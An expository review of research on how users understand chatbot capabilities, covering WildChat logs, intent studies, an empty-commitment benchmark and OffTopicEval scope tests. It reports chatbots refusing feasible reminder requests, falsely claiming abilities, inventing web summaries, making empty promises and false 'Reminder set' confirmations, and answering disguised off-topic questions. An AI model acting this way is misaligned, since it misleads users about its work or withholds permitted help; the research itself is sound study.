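The researchers' counting method may also have widened the gap. They excluded conversations in which a user asked for a plot and accepted Python code that would draw one, since the user may have wanted code all along. This removed many cases in which the chatbot had supplied a program instead of refusing, and so raised the refusal rate among the rest. They had no such rule for web access, but they did apply the rule to algebra, where the refusal rate was only 25.9%, so it can't fully explain the gap.

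The kinds of request that users repeated were those the chatbot rarely refused. O'Brien and colleagues counted each IP address as one person and found that 26 of the 144 people who assumed the chatbot had web access (18%) did so in more than one conversation. These 26 produced nearly half of all the web-access conversations. None of the 62 who asked for non-text output did so again, though about six would have if they had repeated requests as often as the algebra users. An IP address only approximates a person, because people share connections and move between them.

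There are two possible explanations for why users repeat a mistaken request less often after a visible failure. The first is that the failure corrects them. Someone who asks for a picture and gets none learns that the chatbot can't draw, while someone who receives a plausible but invented summary of a web page sees no sign of a mistake. The second is that disappointed users may stop using the chatbot, in which case the log contains no second request whether or not they have changed their minds. People who receive an invented summary have more reason to come back, so their mistake appears in the log again.

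Other chatbot logs suggest that people leaving could matter a great deal. Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, studied 1,685 users of a Taiwanese bank's chatbot. In about 18% of responses to a failed exchange, users stopped using the chatbot for more than ten days, and 45% of these departures came after a single failure. But the study excluded requests outside the bank's service, so these users left because the chatbot misunderstood something it was supposed to handle. They could also turn to the bank's website, app or branches.

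People are more persistent when they have fewer alternatives. For *Collaborating with a Text-Based Chatbot*, Rapp, Boldi and colleagues (2023) read 1,060 conversations with an Italian telecoms company's chatbot. In more than two-thirds of them, users kept cooperating despite misunderstandings. The researchers suggest that these customers had pressing problems, such as unwanted charges or a broken connection, and that the company's other channels could be slow to respond. Users of the free WildChat chatbots were probably more like the bank's customers. They had no account to give up, and someone who wanted a picture could try an image generator.

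O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their data can't separate the two explanations, though the data contain some clues. People who asked for non-text output had fewer conversations in the log than the other groups, as one would expect if they had left. But after the researchers adjusted for the number of conversations each person had, the groups still differed in how often they repeated a request, which is weak evidence that leaving doesn't explain everything. Both explanations could also be true, because a person who leaves after a refusal may have understood it.

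Even a clear refusal doesn't always convince a user that a chatbot can't do something. One user pasted lists of stock symbols and asked for graphs of their prices five times, although the chatbot had replied that it could not create images. On the fifth attempt, the user told the chatbot that it could take screenshots of results from Python, which it also could not do. Other users adapted straight away. When the chatbot said it couldn't open a link, some pasted in the text of the page.

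Repeating a request may not require a firm belief either. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot during 2024 and found that individuals changed their habits very little, even though newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. Pasting a link takes almost no effort, and the reply may be useful even if the chatbot never opened the page, as with the Titanic dataset. Some of the 26 people who kept giving the chatbot links may have been doing what had worked well enough before.

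### Asking the chatbot what it can do

Some users in the log asked the chatbot directly whether it could run code or make pictures. A question like this shows that the user is unsure rather than mistaken, and asking seems a sensible way to find out. But the answer comes from the same language model as every other reply, so it can be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues saw the chatbot claim abilities it lacked, and saw users refuse to believe it when it correctly said it couldn't do something.

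In one conversation, the user asked the chatbot to compare two files shared through Google Drive. The chatbot asked for the files as attachments, but when the user asked how to attach them, it replied that it could not receive files. In another conversation, the chatbot declined to decode a piece of text, and the user insisted that it could. The chatbot then said that it could simulate the code in its own environment and predict the output, but could not execute code "in the traditional sense". A user who had seen a chatbot change its account of what it could do would have some reason to keep pushing after the next refusal.

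A chatbot can also be right to refuse a request but give the wrong reason. The chatbot refused one request to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when in fact it had no access to the internet. A user who believed this explanation would have mistaken a missing capability for a rule, and might have expected a differently worded request to succeed.

More careful questioning sometimes produced a better answer. A user playing a chess-like game asked the chatbot to choose a rook's moves with a random function, and it reported the numbers 3 and 2 as if it had called one. Several messages later, the user asked whether a real program had produced the numbers or the chatbot had made them up, and the chatbot described them as "purely hypothetical examples". This user already suspected the truth and knew what to ask. Guinzburg, the writer in *Chatbots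 Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discussed ChatGPT's capabilities with it early in their conversation, but it still made false claims about her texts.

### When a request is weak evidence

A request is good evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are much more likely to make the request than people who don't. Requests for a picture of a horse with three heads probably meet this condition. Many others don't, because people make them for reasons unrelated to what they expect from the chatbot.

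Users may be pasting in homework. If an assignment ends with a request for a screenshot of the output, the teacher wanted the screenshot, and the student may not have considered whether a chatbot could supply it. O'Brien and colleagues marked 79 of the 450 conversations (17.6%) as possible coursework, with higher shares for algebra (30.6%) and non-text output (27.4%). Most of these marks came from notes the researchers made when something struck them as homework, so they probably missed some.

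Users may also be testing the chatbot. Someone who types "1+1" probably does not need the answer and may be curious how the chatbot will respond.

Loose or abbreviated wording causes a third problem. Rapp and colleagues found that some telecoms customers used clipped, command-like messages from the start, possibly because they had learned from using other chatbots that short messages work better. One customer who wanted to change their bank details wrote only "New iban". Similarly, a programmer who writes "make plot" may want code that makes a plot, and a researcher who takes the words literally would record a mistake the user never made.

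O'Brien and colleagues dropped several categories for this reason. In a preliminary study they had used eleven, including one for requests to remove every error from a program. Nobody can guarantee that a program is free of errors without running it, so a user who asks for this might assume that the chatbot runs code. But they might only be asking it to be thorough. Users often pasted in error messages from their own computers, which suggests that they did not expect the chatbot to produce them. The team also considered requests to return a long program in full with one change made. A user who asks for this might think the chatbot stores an exact copy, or might only trust it to reproduce the text accurately.

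The researchers did not always agree, even on the categories they kept. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was much lower in the preliminary study than in the later one, partly because some annotators applied a label whenever a misconception seemed plausible, while others applied it only in clear cases. With stricter definitions and a new set of 30 conversations, three annotators reached 0.62, then 0.72 after discussing their differences and narrowing the definition of algebra. With so few conversations, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.83.

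Higher agreement means the annotators read the wording the same way. They could all be wrong about what the user believed, which is why O'Brien and colleagues call their findings "potential" misconceptions.

The rest of the conversation often doesn't clarify the user's assumptions, because most users don't openly react to a failure. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and found that in 79% of those where something went wrong, the user gave no open sign of it. Many of these users had no real opportunity to, since 63% of the conversations contained only one message from the user. Among longer conversations where something went wrong, the user gave no open sign in 50%. A user who says nothing after receiving an invented summary may have believed it, or may have noticed the problem and left.

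Requests also reveal much more about capabilities that users wrongly expect than about those they wrongly rule out. A bank customer who assumes that the chatbot can't send reminders never asks for one, so the log doesn't record the assumption. Sometimes a workaround reveals it. In this log, users who pasted in an earlier answer before asking a follow-up question apparently assumed, correctly, that the chatbot would not remember it.

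### The same requests today

These conversations took place in 2023 and 2024, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and no tools. Many current assistants can search the web, run code, produce images and remember earlier conversations, so a user who gives one a link and writes "look at this website" may be making a reasonable request. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that several of their eight categories would not count as misconceptions if the assistant had the relevant tools switched on. Their counts therefore describe what some people expected of one deployment. WildChat's users were also more technical than most, and the study covered only conversations with Python code.

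A better language model alone would not have made most of these requests valid. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 single-message WildChat requests to newer models and found far fewer failures, but they ran the models without the tools included in the finished products. A newer model might be more likely to respond that it can't open a page, but it would still need a tool to read one.

Pasting a link can still be a mistake with some chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of an employer-provided chatbot that can search the company's documents but not the internet. Meanwhile, a person who learned in 2023 that chatbots can't open links may still be copying whole pages into an assistant that could open the links itself.

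## What the distribution of intents in conversation logs reveals

A log of a million conversations shows which kinds of request are common. Researchers summarise such a log by its intent distribution, the share of conversations with each purpose, such as looking up a fact or generating text. If only 2% of a chatbot's conversations are requests for images, the reason may be that few users realise it can make them. Users may also want few images, or those who asked once and were refused may have left.

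### Sorting conversations and comparing logs

Conversation logs are too large for people to read in full, so researchers define each intent and have a language model apply the definitions. Hicke and Tomlinson used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort their Bing Copilot conversations into nine intents. The model read each conversation, wrote a sentence about what the user wanted, and chose one label. Its instructions were to label "gmail" as website navigation, a simple factual question as information lookup, and a request for recommendations or comparisons as information gathering. The other six intents are translation or conversion, summarisation, analysis, image creation, text generation, and open-ended discovery, which includes chatting out of curiosity or boredom.

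These labels lose some of what matters for mental models. Each conversation gets only one, so if a bank customer asks about a fee and then wants a letter of complaint, the label leaves out one of the two requests. The labels also describe what users want, not what they assume the chatbot can do. A request to summarise a pasted article has the same intent as a request to summarise a linked one, though only the second presupposes web access. The model that assigns the labels also makes mistakes. Hicke and Tomlinson adapted their instructions from an earlier project, in which GPT-4's intent labels matched the consensus of human annotators with a kappa of only 0.57.

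A common way to compare two intent distributions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ. If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions and *M* is their average, then

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over the intents. Suppose that 80% of requests to one bank's chatbot are lookups and 20% are for text generation, while at another bank the shares are 40% and 60%. The average distribution is 60% and 40%. For the first bank, the sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4), or about 0.132. For the other bank it is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.4), or about 0.117. Half of each gives a divergence of about 0.125. This number measures how much the two banks differ, but not which intents are responsible or why.

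Hicke and Tomlinson used the measure to compare Copilot with WildChat, the log from the free chatbots without tools. WildChat users' intents diverged by 0.34 from those of the least active Copilot users (1 to 10 days of use) and by 0.26 from those of the most active (26 days or more). The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, which affects the size of these numbers, so they are mainly useful for comparison with each other. The subjects of the conversations showed the same pattern. Even among WildChat's least active users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% were about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among the least active Copilot users.

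WildChat is therefore skewed towards the kinds of request that heavy users make, though few of its users came back. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 95% had only one conversation, counting each IP address as a person. Automated messages also distort the log. In the full release, which runs to July 2025, 39% of conversations open with a 500-character block that appears in at least 100 conversations. Most of the top templates surged after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left that period out of their main analysis. These features of WildChat are another reason not to generalise from O'Brien and colleagues' counts of mistaken requests.

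### Need, belief and staying

Three things have to be true before a request appears in a log. A person needs something, thinks the chatbot might provide it, and is still using the chatbot when the need arises. The share of requests with intent *i* is then

share of *i* = *nᵢbᵢrᵢ* / Σ *nⱼbⱼrⱼ*

where *nᵢ* is the share of people's needs that are of this kind, *bᵢ* is the proportion of people with the need who think the chatbot can serve it, *rᵢ* is the proportion who are still using it, and the sum runs over all intents. The log shows only the share, which many combinations of the other three can produce.

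Populations with different needs can produce the same share of image requests in a log. In one hypothetical population, 20 of users' 100 needs are for images, but only one user in ten thinks the assistant can make them. Two people ask for an image, and the other 18 settle for a written description. In another population, only two of the 100 needs are for images, and everyone knows the assistant can make them. Image requests make up 2% of both logs. If the 18 doubters had asked for nothing, the share in the first log would be two out of 82, or 2.4%, which would be hardly any easier to interpret.

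A log can also show the same figure because users have left. Suppose four of an assistant's 100 users come for images and all four ask, but the assistant can't make them. If two of those four leave, as disappointed WildChat users may have done, the next month's log has two people asking for images among 98, again about 2%.

How the company should respond to its 2% depends on which of these explanations is true. It could tell people about a feature they don't know they have, build one they have asked for, or do nothing. Similarly, chat logs contain almost no requests to do something later, but people may not want this from a chatbot or may not think it's possible.

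Comparing how people use different chatbots doesn't establish what they think each one does well. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. Information seeking made up 63.3% of users' messages on Perplexity, which is designed for search, but 34.2% on ChatGPT. Technical help was most common on Claude, at 17.0%. Yan and colleagues conclude that users match their requests to each chatbot's perceived strengths. Some probably do, but programmers may also prefer Claude and ask it about programming because that's what they need help with. Users also chose which conversations to share, and they may share a well-sourced answer more readily than help with a spreadsheet.

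Choices within one product are somewhat better evidence. Anthropic (2026) looked at paying users of its chatbot, Claude, who could choose between models. They used the most capable class, Opus, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. They all had the same options, so availability can't explain the gap. People may switch to Opus when they expect a task to be hard. But the gap would also appear if programmers always used Opus and students rarely did, perhaps to avoid reaching their usage limits.

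### Presenting the same scope in two ways

Random assignment solves part of this problem, because two randomly chosen groups should have similar needs. In *Different but Equal*, Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a Brazilian chatbot that gave advice on three low-risk investments: savings accounts, treasury bonds and bank certificates (CDBs). In one version, a single chatbot adviser gave every reply. In the other, the adviser moderated a group chat with three named experts, one for each investment, whose messages had different colours. The same software produced the replies in both versions. Participants imagined that they had won a month's salary and wanted to invest it for two years. Of the 99 participants, 69 finished.

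Pinhanez and colleagues labelled the intent of each message and analysed the conversations with 5 to 25 user messages, which left 19 with the single adviser and 22 with the team. On average, questions about the three investments made up 36% of a conversation with the single adviser and 47% with the team. Questions about general finance or other investments made up 17% and 10%. They infer that people who saw the team understood the system's scope better and could therefore better predict its behaviour.

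The statistical evidence for this is weak. The researchers noticed the differences in a graph and then ran one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. For questions about the three investments, the test gave *p* = 0.045. A test that allowed for a difference in either direction would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper's table of intents also contains errors. The counts for the team version add up to 299, but the printed total is 362, the number of messages participants sent in all the team conversations, including those the researchers had excluded. Subtracting the single adviser's counts from the combined counts gives a team total of 266, which fits nearly all the printed percentages.

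The discrepancy matters because the table lists 30 messages to the team about investments other than its three, which would mean the team received a larger share of such questions than the single adviser did. The combined totals and the percentages imply there was only one such message. With the corrected counts, questions about the three investments make up 38% of all messages to the single adviser and 49% of those to the team, so the main finding still holds.

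A higher share of questions about the three investments may still not mean better understanding. The single adviser also began by naming the investments, so both groups were told the scope and the experiment varied how they saw it. Seeing three experts may encourage people to ask each of them something. In a follow-up study with 16 people, one participant asked what a CDB was and then asked the same about treasury bonds. Another said, "I'm thinking here to whom I'm going to ask now." A third gave the researchers' interpretation some support, explaining that the three experts had shown which investments the system covered and that it hadn't occurred to them to ask about others.

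Many of the questions that were not about the three investments were reasonable, such as what liquidity is, because the adviser had invited people to ask about definitions and liquidity. Only questions about other investments were clearly out of scope, and there were eight of these with the single adviser and one with the team. Messages dealing with failures made up about 12% of the total with the single adviser and 11% with the team, a difference that should have been larger if the team had given people a much better idea of what the system could answer.

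### Do users learn, or do different users arrive?

If people learn a chatbot's scope by using it, experienced users should get better results. Anthropic's report *Learning curves* finds that they do. During a week in February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than everyone else's. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country. The report's summary describes the difference as a 10% higher success rate.

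Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same people over time and found much less improvement. They chose users who had not appeared in the first three months of 2024, so that most would be new, and compared the first 25% of each person's active days with the last 25%. Users' messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and the share of completed tasks rose by 0–2%.

Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much over the same period. Information lookup fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. New users accounted for most of this change. The most active users already differed from the others in their first conversations, so their habits did not come mainly from practice.

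These results are easier to compare if we separate three effects. A learning effect is a change in the same person. A cohort effect is a difference, present from the first conversation, between people who join at different times. A selection effect appears when the people who leave differ from those who stay.

Selection alone could produce a gap as large as Anthropic's. If 100 people bring the same kind of task to a chatbot, and half write clear requests and succeed 80% of the time while the rest write vague ones and succeed 60% of the time, the average is 70%. Six months later, all the clear writers still use the chatbot, but half of the vague ones have given up. The average among the remaining 75 people is 73.3%, although nobody has learned anything. Comparing only people with the same kind of task wouldn't remove this difference, because everyone in the example already has the same kind.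 Anthropic acknowledges that its data include nobody who signed up a year earlier and then stopped using Claude.

Cohort effects seem to work in opposite directions on Claude and Copilot. The newest Claude users were more casual, with 44% of their conversations for personal purposes, compared with 38% among people who had joined a year earlier. If the early users were already more skilled when they joined, comparing old and new users will exaggerate how much they learned from experience. On Copilot, later arrivals brought more complex tasks, so comparing old and new users on a single day could hide some learning.

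Hicke and Tomlinson's study avoids this problem by following individuals, so it is better evidence about whether people change. But they followed each person for at most six months, which is when Anthropic's experienced group begins, so they would have missed any slower learning. Changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in their averages. Together, the two studies suggest at most that people improve a little in their first months and that much of the gap between experienced and new users has other causes.

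Hicke and Tomlinson suggest that Copilot's users learned as a population even though individuals hardly changed. People who started using it later may have heard from friends or the news that a chatbot can draft a letter as well as look up a fact. But the intent distribution would look the same if they simply had more letters to write.

### The weakness of measured success

In both studies, a language model judged from the conversation whether the user had succeeded. Hicke and Tomlinson tested their version by labelling a sample of 300 WildChat conversations themselves, leaving out those that weren't in English. They agreed with each other on only 62% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.25. Most disagreements were about conversations with no definite task, such as one in which the user says "Hi" and the chatbot asks how it can help. One researcher counted these as completed and the other did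 not.

The language model agreed with one researcher on 52% of the sample and with the other on 39%. These figures understate agreement across the whole log, because the researchers deliberately sampled many conversations that the model had labelled incomplete, which are rare in the log. After correcting for this, they estimate agreement of 72% and 81%. But they still treat completion mainly as a sign that the user had a concrete task. More active users may have "completed" more tasks partly because they opened fewer conversations with only a greeting.

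A judge given only the conversation would also count a false "Reminder set" message as a success if the customer said thank you and left. Anthropic's measure, which is Claude's own assessment, has the same limitation.

Success rates can also rise because people stop trying things that failed. The number of different intents and subjects in Copilot users' conversations fell by about 10–30% between the first and last quarters of their active days. These users may have tried several things and kept those that worked, but they may also have given up too early on things the chatbot could do or lost interest in experimenting. The number would also fall if they had fewer conversations.

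### Early habits and new topics

People settle quickly into a way of phrasing requests. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. They separated what each user asked for from the wording around it, so that in "Please write a Python program", the request is for the program and "please" is part of the wording. They then counted how many different kinds of each a user had tried. For the 2,032 users with at least ten conversations over at least 15 days, the averages after *i* conversations closely fitted these curves:

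kinds of request ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898

kinds of wording ≈ 1.004 log(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 conversations, the curves show about 14 kinds of request but only three or four kinds of wording. Much of the variety in wording appears within the first five conversations.

This finding is compatible with the narrowing on Copilot, because people can keep bringing new requests to a chatbot while using it for fewer kinds of task. Zhu and colleagues counted a request as new if its text differed enough from the user's earlier ones, so if a person asked for a story about pirates and then one about a divorce, the second request might count as new. Hicke and Tomlinson counted broad categories, and both stories would fall under text generation.

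Zhu and colleagues argue that early wording shapes later wording. Among people who wrote "please" in their first five conversations, 29% of later requests contained it, compared with 2.5% among everyone else. But polite people would produce this pattern even if their early conversations had no influence on them. The researchers tried to rule this out with a statistical model that gives each person their own general tendency to use a word. However, they have only one set of first conversations per person, so they cannot separate the effect of typing "please" early on from an existing tendency to type it.

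People whose early wording was more varied also used the chatbots for longer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that designers should show new users a wider range of approaches. This might help, but people who planned to use a chatbot a lot may have experimented more for that reason.

Stable wording is also weak evidence of a stable mental model. A person can learn that a chatbot reads files and still open every request with "can you". There is some evidence that people change their wording when the product visibly changes. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first requests to the new model differed more in wording from their last requests to the old one than those earlier requests differed from each other. But these people chose to try the new model, and some may have switched because they had a new kind of task, which could also explain the change in wording.

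The ChatGPT users in Karnam and colleagues' study covered a wider range of topics over time, on average. The researchers recruited 300 people who used their legal right to a copy of their data and donated their conversation histories, about 138,000 conversations. They measured the variety of each person's topics with Shannon diversity, which is 0 for someone who sticks to one topic and rises as conversations spread evenly over more of them. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the researchers used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from just under three equally common topics to between five and six.

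Karnam and colleagues see this as a sign of growing trust and reliance. But everyone in the study had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so people who tried ChatGPT and gave up are missing. The rise also became much steeper after the release of GPT-4o, which added voice and other features. People who began to ask about more topics may have learned what ChatGPT could already do, which would have made their mental model more accurate. Or they may have noticed that it could now do more, which may only have kept their mental model up to date.

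### Asking, doing and expressing

Some studies use a simpler scheme from OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. It divides users' intents into asking (seeking information or advice), doing (having the chatbot perform a task) and expressing (most of the rest, such as sharing a feeling). The scheme looks useful for studying mental models, because someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine should mostly ask, and someone who thinks of it as an assistant should hand over tasks. Asking was the most common intent in OpenAI's worldwide data.

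In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the scheme to 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their shares are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because they defined expressing more narrowly, as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and put leftover messages in a separate category. Asking was again the most common intent in every country. Expressing grew from a few percent of conversations to about a fifth.

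This growth happened within individuals. Among 449 long-term users, the share of expressing rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, which were typically 20 months apart. Asking fell by 10.6 points and doing by 3.0. Expressing increased for 81% of them. These people changed much more than Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot users did, over a much longer period.

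Users' own experience with ChatGPT may not have caused the change, though. If it had, people who started in 2024 should have lagged behind those who started in 2022 or 2023 on any given date. Instead, the two groups moved almost in parallel, with an average gap of only 2.7 points, which suggests a cause that affected everyone at once. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that the models became more conversational over these years, which may have led users to share more personal material.

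The classifier also overstates how common expressing is. When one of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, only 35% of the classifier's "expressing" labels were correct, though it identified 78% of the true cases. If the classifier applies the label to 20 of every 100 conversations, about seven of those labels are correct. Since those seven are 78% of the true cases, the real number is about nine. This estimate is rough because the sample is small. Many of the errors were conversations in which someone described a personal situation and then asked a question about it.

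That combination is more informative about mental models than the label. The researchers read 400 of the conversations labelled as expressing and found that nearly all contained a request. In one, a user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. Someone who writes this way apparently expects the chatbot to take personal details into account, which a person typing into a search engine usually doesn't. This expectation is visible in the text of the conversations but not in the share labelled as expressing.

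### Data that would show what users understand

To learn what users understand, researchers need evidence beyond the requests themselves, such as surveys linked to the logs. The company in the earlier example could ask a sample of users whether the assistant can make images and whether they had wanted one in the past month. If 20% of needs were for images but only one user in ten thought the assistant could make them, the answers would be very different from those of users who all knew about the feature but rarely wanted images. The survey would also have to include people who had stopped using the assistant, since the logs no longer record anything from them.

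Karnam and colleagues came close to doing this. Their 300 donors also filled in a survey, in which 60% said they preferred AI tools to traditional search engines for finding information. But the questions covered how often and why people used chatbots, not what they thought ChatGPT could do. A few extra questions about its capabilities, repeated every few months, would have shown whether people's beliefs became more accurate as their topics became more varied.

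The other way is to randomly vary what users are told. The company could show half of its new users a sentence saying that the assistant makes images. Suppose that 20 of every 100 needs are for images but only one user in ten knows about the feature, so users make two image requests per 100 needs. If everyone who sees the sentence believes it, their requests will rise to 20. If instead everyone already knew about the feature and only two of every 100 needs were for images, requests would stay at two. Needs should be similar in the two halves, so a lasting difference in requests would come from the sentence.

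The sentence might also make people ask for pictures they don't need, just as having three investment experts may have prompted people to ask each one a question. The company could check for this by asking both halves what the assistant can do and seeing whether the difference lasts after the novelty has worn off. It would also need to count everyone it assigned to each half, including those who left. Otherwise, if the sentence drove away disappointed users, the company could mistake their absence for learning among those who stayed.

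## Whether chatbots keep to their scope and describe it correctly

Knowing a chatbot's scope helps a user predict its behaviour only if the chatbot stays within it. Some limits hold whatever the language model writes. A bank's chatbot with no scheduler can't send a reminder, even if it says it will. Other limits exist only as instructions to the model. If the bank tells its chatbot to discuss only the bank's products, the model can still answer a question about tax, and sometimes it will.

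### Promises the product cannot keep

Tang and colleagues define an empty commitment as a chatbot's promise to act after the current turn when nothing in its tools or the way it runs can carry out that promise. A promised reminder is empty if the chatbot has no scheduler, "I'll email you the summary" is empty if it has no email tool, and "a colleague will call you back" is empty if it has no way to pass the request to staff. Whether a commitment is empty depends on the chatbot's set-up at the time of the reply, so a researcher can identify one without waiting to see whether the promised action happens.

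False confirmations such as "Reminder set" also counted as failures, as did promises to do something when the chatbot had the tools for it but didn't use them. Honest refusals and questions such as "What time?" did not count as failures.

The test used 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and remembering something for next time. Tang and colleagues first looked for such requests in WildChat and another public chat log, but they rejected every candidate on review because people asked those chatbots to produce text and hardly ever to act later. They instead took 114 requests from commands to voice assistants and 26 from customer-support data, and wrote the other 153 from templates. People who talk to voice assistants do want reminders, so the lack of such requests in the chat logs probably reflects what people expected of chatbots more than what they needed.

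Four open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered the requests in five set-ups. Their instructions did not mention whether they could act after the conversation.

| Set-up | Responses that failed |
|--|--|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same, plus memory across conversations | 28.8% |
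| The same, plus tickets to human staff | 23.7% |

When the four models had no tools, 37.2% of their responses contained an empty promise and 8.7% falsely stated that an action had been taken. In 41.2% of responses, the models honestly declined or told users how to get the result themselves. The best model failed in 35.5% of responses and the worst in 59.7%.

The 45.9% failure rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. When the tests also included a customer-support version of the chatbot, 82.0% of responses to requests to remember something were failures, compared with 18.8% for requests to monitor something. The templates produced more failures (51.7%) than the voice commands (26.2%) or the support requests (12.0%). The automatic checker also flagged some replies that were not failures. Removing every reply of the kind that human annotators cleared, without adding any failures the checker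 missed, still leaves a rate of at least 31.5%.

A frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of responses when it had no tools, and never falsely claimed to have done something in 5,860 responses across all the set-ups. The model was judging its own responses, but the gap is so wide that lenient judging probably doesn't explain all of it. But a bank's customer usually can't tell whether the chatbot runs on a frontier model or a much smaller one.

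Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the open-weight models. The simplest adds a few facts to the instructions, for example that the model runs only when the user sends a message. A "capability card" goes further by telling the model to call the right tool immediately, never promise an action that isn't scheduled, and admit when no tool can help. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

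| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests with a scheduler |
|--|--|--|--|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

With no tools, none of the requests is feasible, so refusing them all does no harm. With a scheduler, the card made models turn down reminders they could have set. Rewriting did less harm, although it raised refusals by 5.0 points in the set-up with memory. It replaces a false promise with an honest reply but can't set the missing reminder.

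Even without any fix, Qwen3.5 refused 15.0% of the requests that its scheduler could have served, and Gemma 4 refused 9.3%. A customer who reads "I can't set reminders" may therefore be misinformed about what the product can do.

These failures were rare in older conversations. A sample of 49,368 WildChat replies gave an estimated rate of 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000. When people checked 49 of the detected cases, they confirmed only seven, which would lower the rate to about 0.4 per 1,000. Most of the false alarms were promises inside stories or emails that the user had asked for. The benchmark's much higher rates apply when users ask a chatbot to do something later, and more people will ask as products add reminders and monitoring.

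A chatbot that misdescribes its scope can mislead users who learn the scope from its replies, but users who already know the scope can still predict what it will do. For example, a customer who knows that the chatbot has no scheduler can correctly predict that no reminder will arrive, even if the chatbot promises one.

### Answering outside an assigned subject

To limit a chatbot to one subject, companies usually give the model written instructions before the user's first message. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. They wrote a set for each of 21 assistants, including one for a bank. Each set described the assistant's role, what it should handle, what it must refuse and how to reply to off-topic questions, with examples.

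Every assistant then received three kinds of question. Some were on topic. Others were 3,351 multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge exam, which had nothing to do with the assistant's job. The rest were the same exam questions after another language model had reworded them to look on topic. These are the results in English for six commercial models:

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
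|--|--|--|--|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

A user who knows an assistant's subject might predict that it will answer every on-topic question and refuse all others. This prediction would be right for nearly every question with Claude Opus 4.1. It would be wrong for more than nine in ten plain off-topic questions with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and for about a third of on-topic questions with GPT-4o mini. All three models had the same instructions, so knowing the instructions was not enough to predict which questions an assistant would answer.

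Open-weight models varied even more. The largest Qwen-3 model refused 99.3% of plain off-topic questions and 28.7% of disguised ones, while the smaller Llama-3.1 refused 25.5% and 1.6%.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced many of them, so the percentages may not apply to products on sale today. The plain questions are more relevant to most users than the disguised ones, because few bank customers would disguise an exam question as a banking question. The disguised questions matter more to companies worried about misuse.

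Neither kind of question covers the cases that are hardest to predict. For example, a customer might ask the bank's chatbot whether the interest on a savings account is taxable, which is partly about the bank and partly about tax. The benchmark leaves out such questions because three annotators had to agree that each on-topic question belonged to the subject, and the off-topic questions came from an unrelated exam. High scores therefore show only that a model answers questions clearly within its scope and declines those far outside it.

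A chatbot can also get worse at keeping to its scope during a conversation. Lei and colleagues asked a human-resources assistant a disguised off-topic question that it was likely to answer, followed by plain off-topic questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate on the plain questions was 99.6% without the disguised question and 53.0% after it. Qwen-3 (30B)'s rate fell from 99.9% to 80.6%, while Mistral's and Gemma-3's hardly changed. With some models, then, a user who has received one off-topic answer has more reason to expect another in the same conversation than in a new one.

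The length of a conversation alone may have a similar effect. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated long conversations in which a user sets a constraint for the assistant to follow. Even with a single constraint, models followed it less accurately as the conversation grew, with drops of more than 11%. These constraints came from the user, and models may follow a company's instructions more or less reliably.

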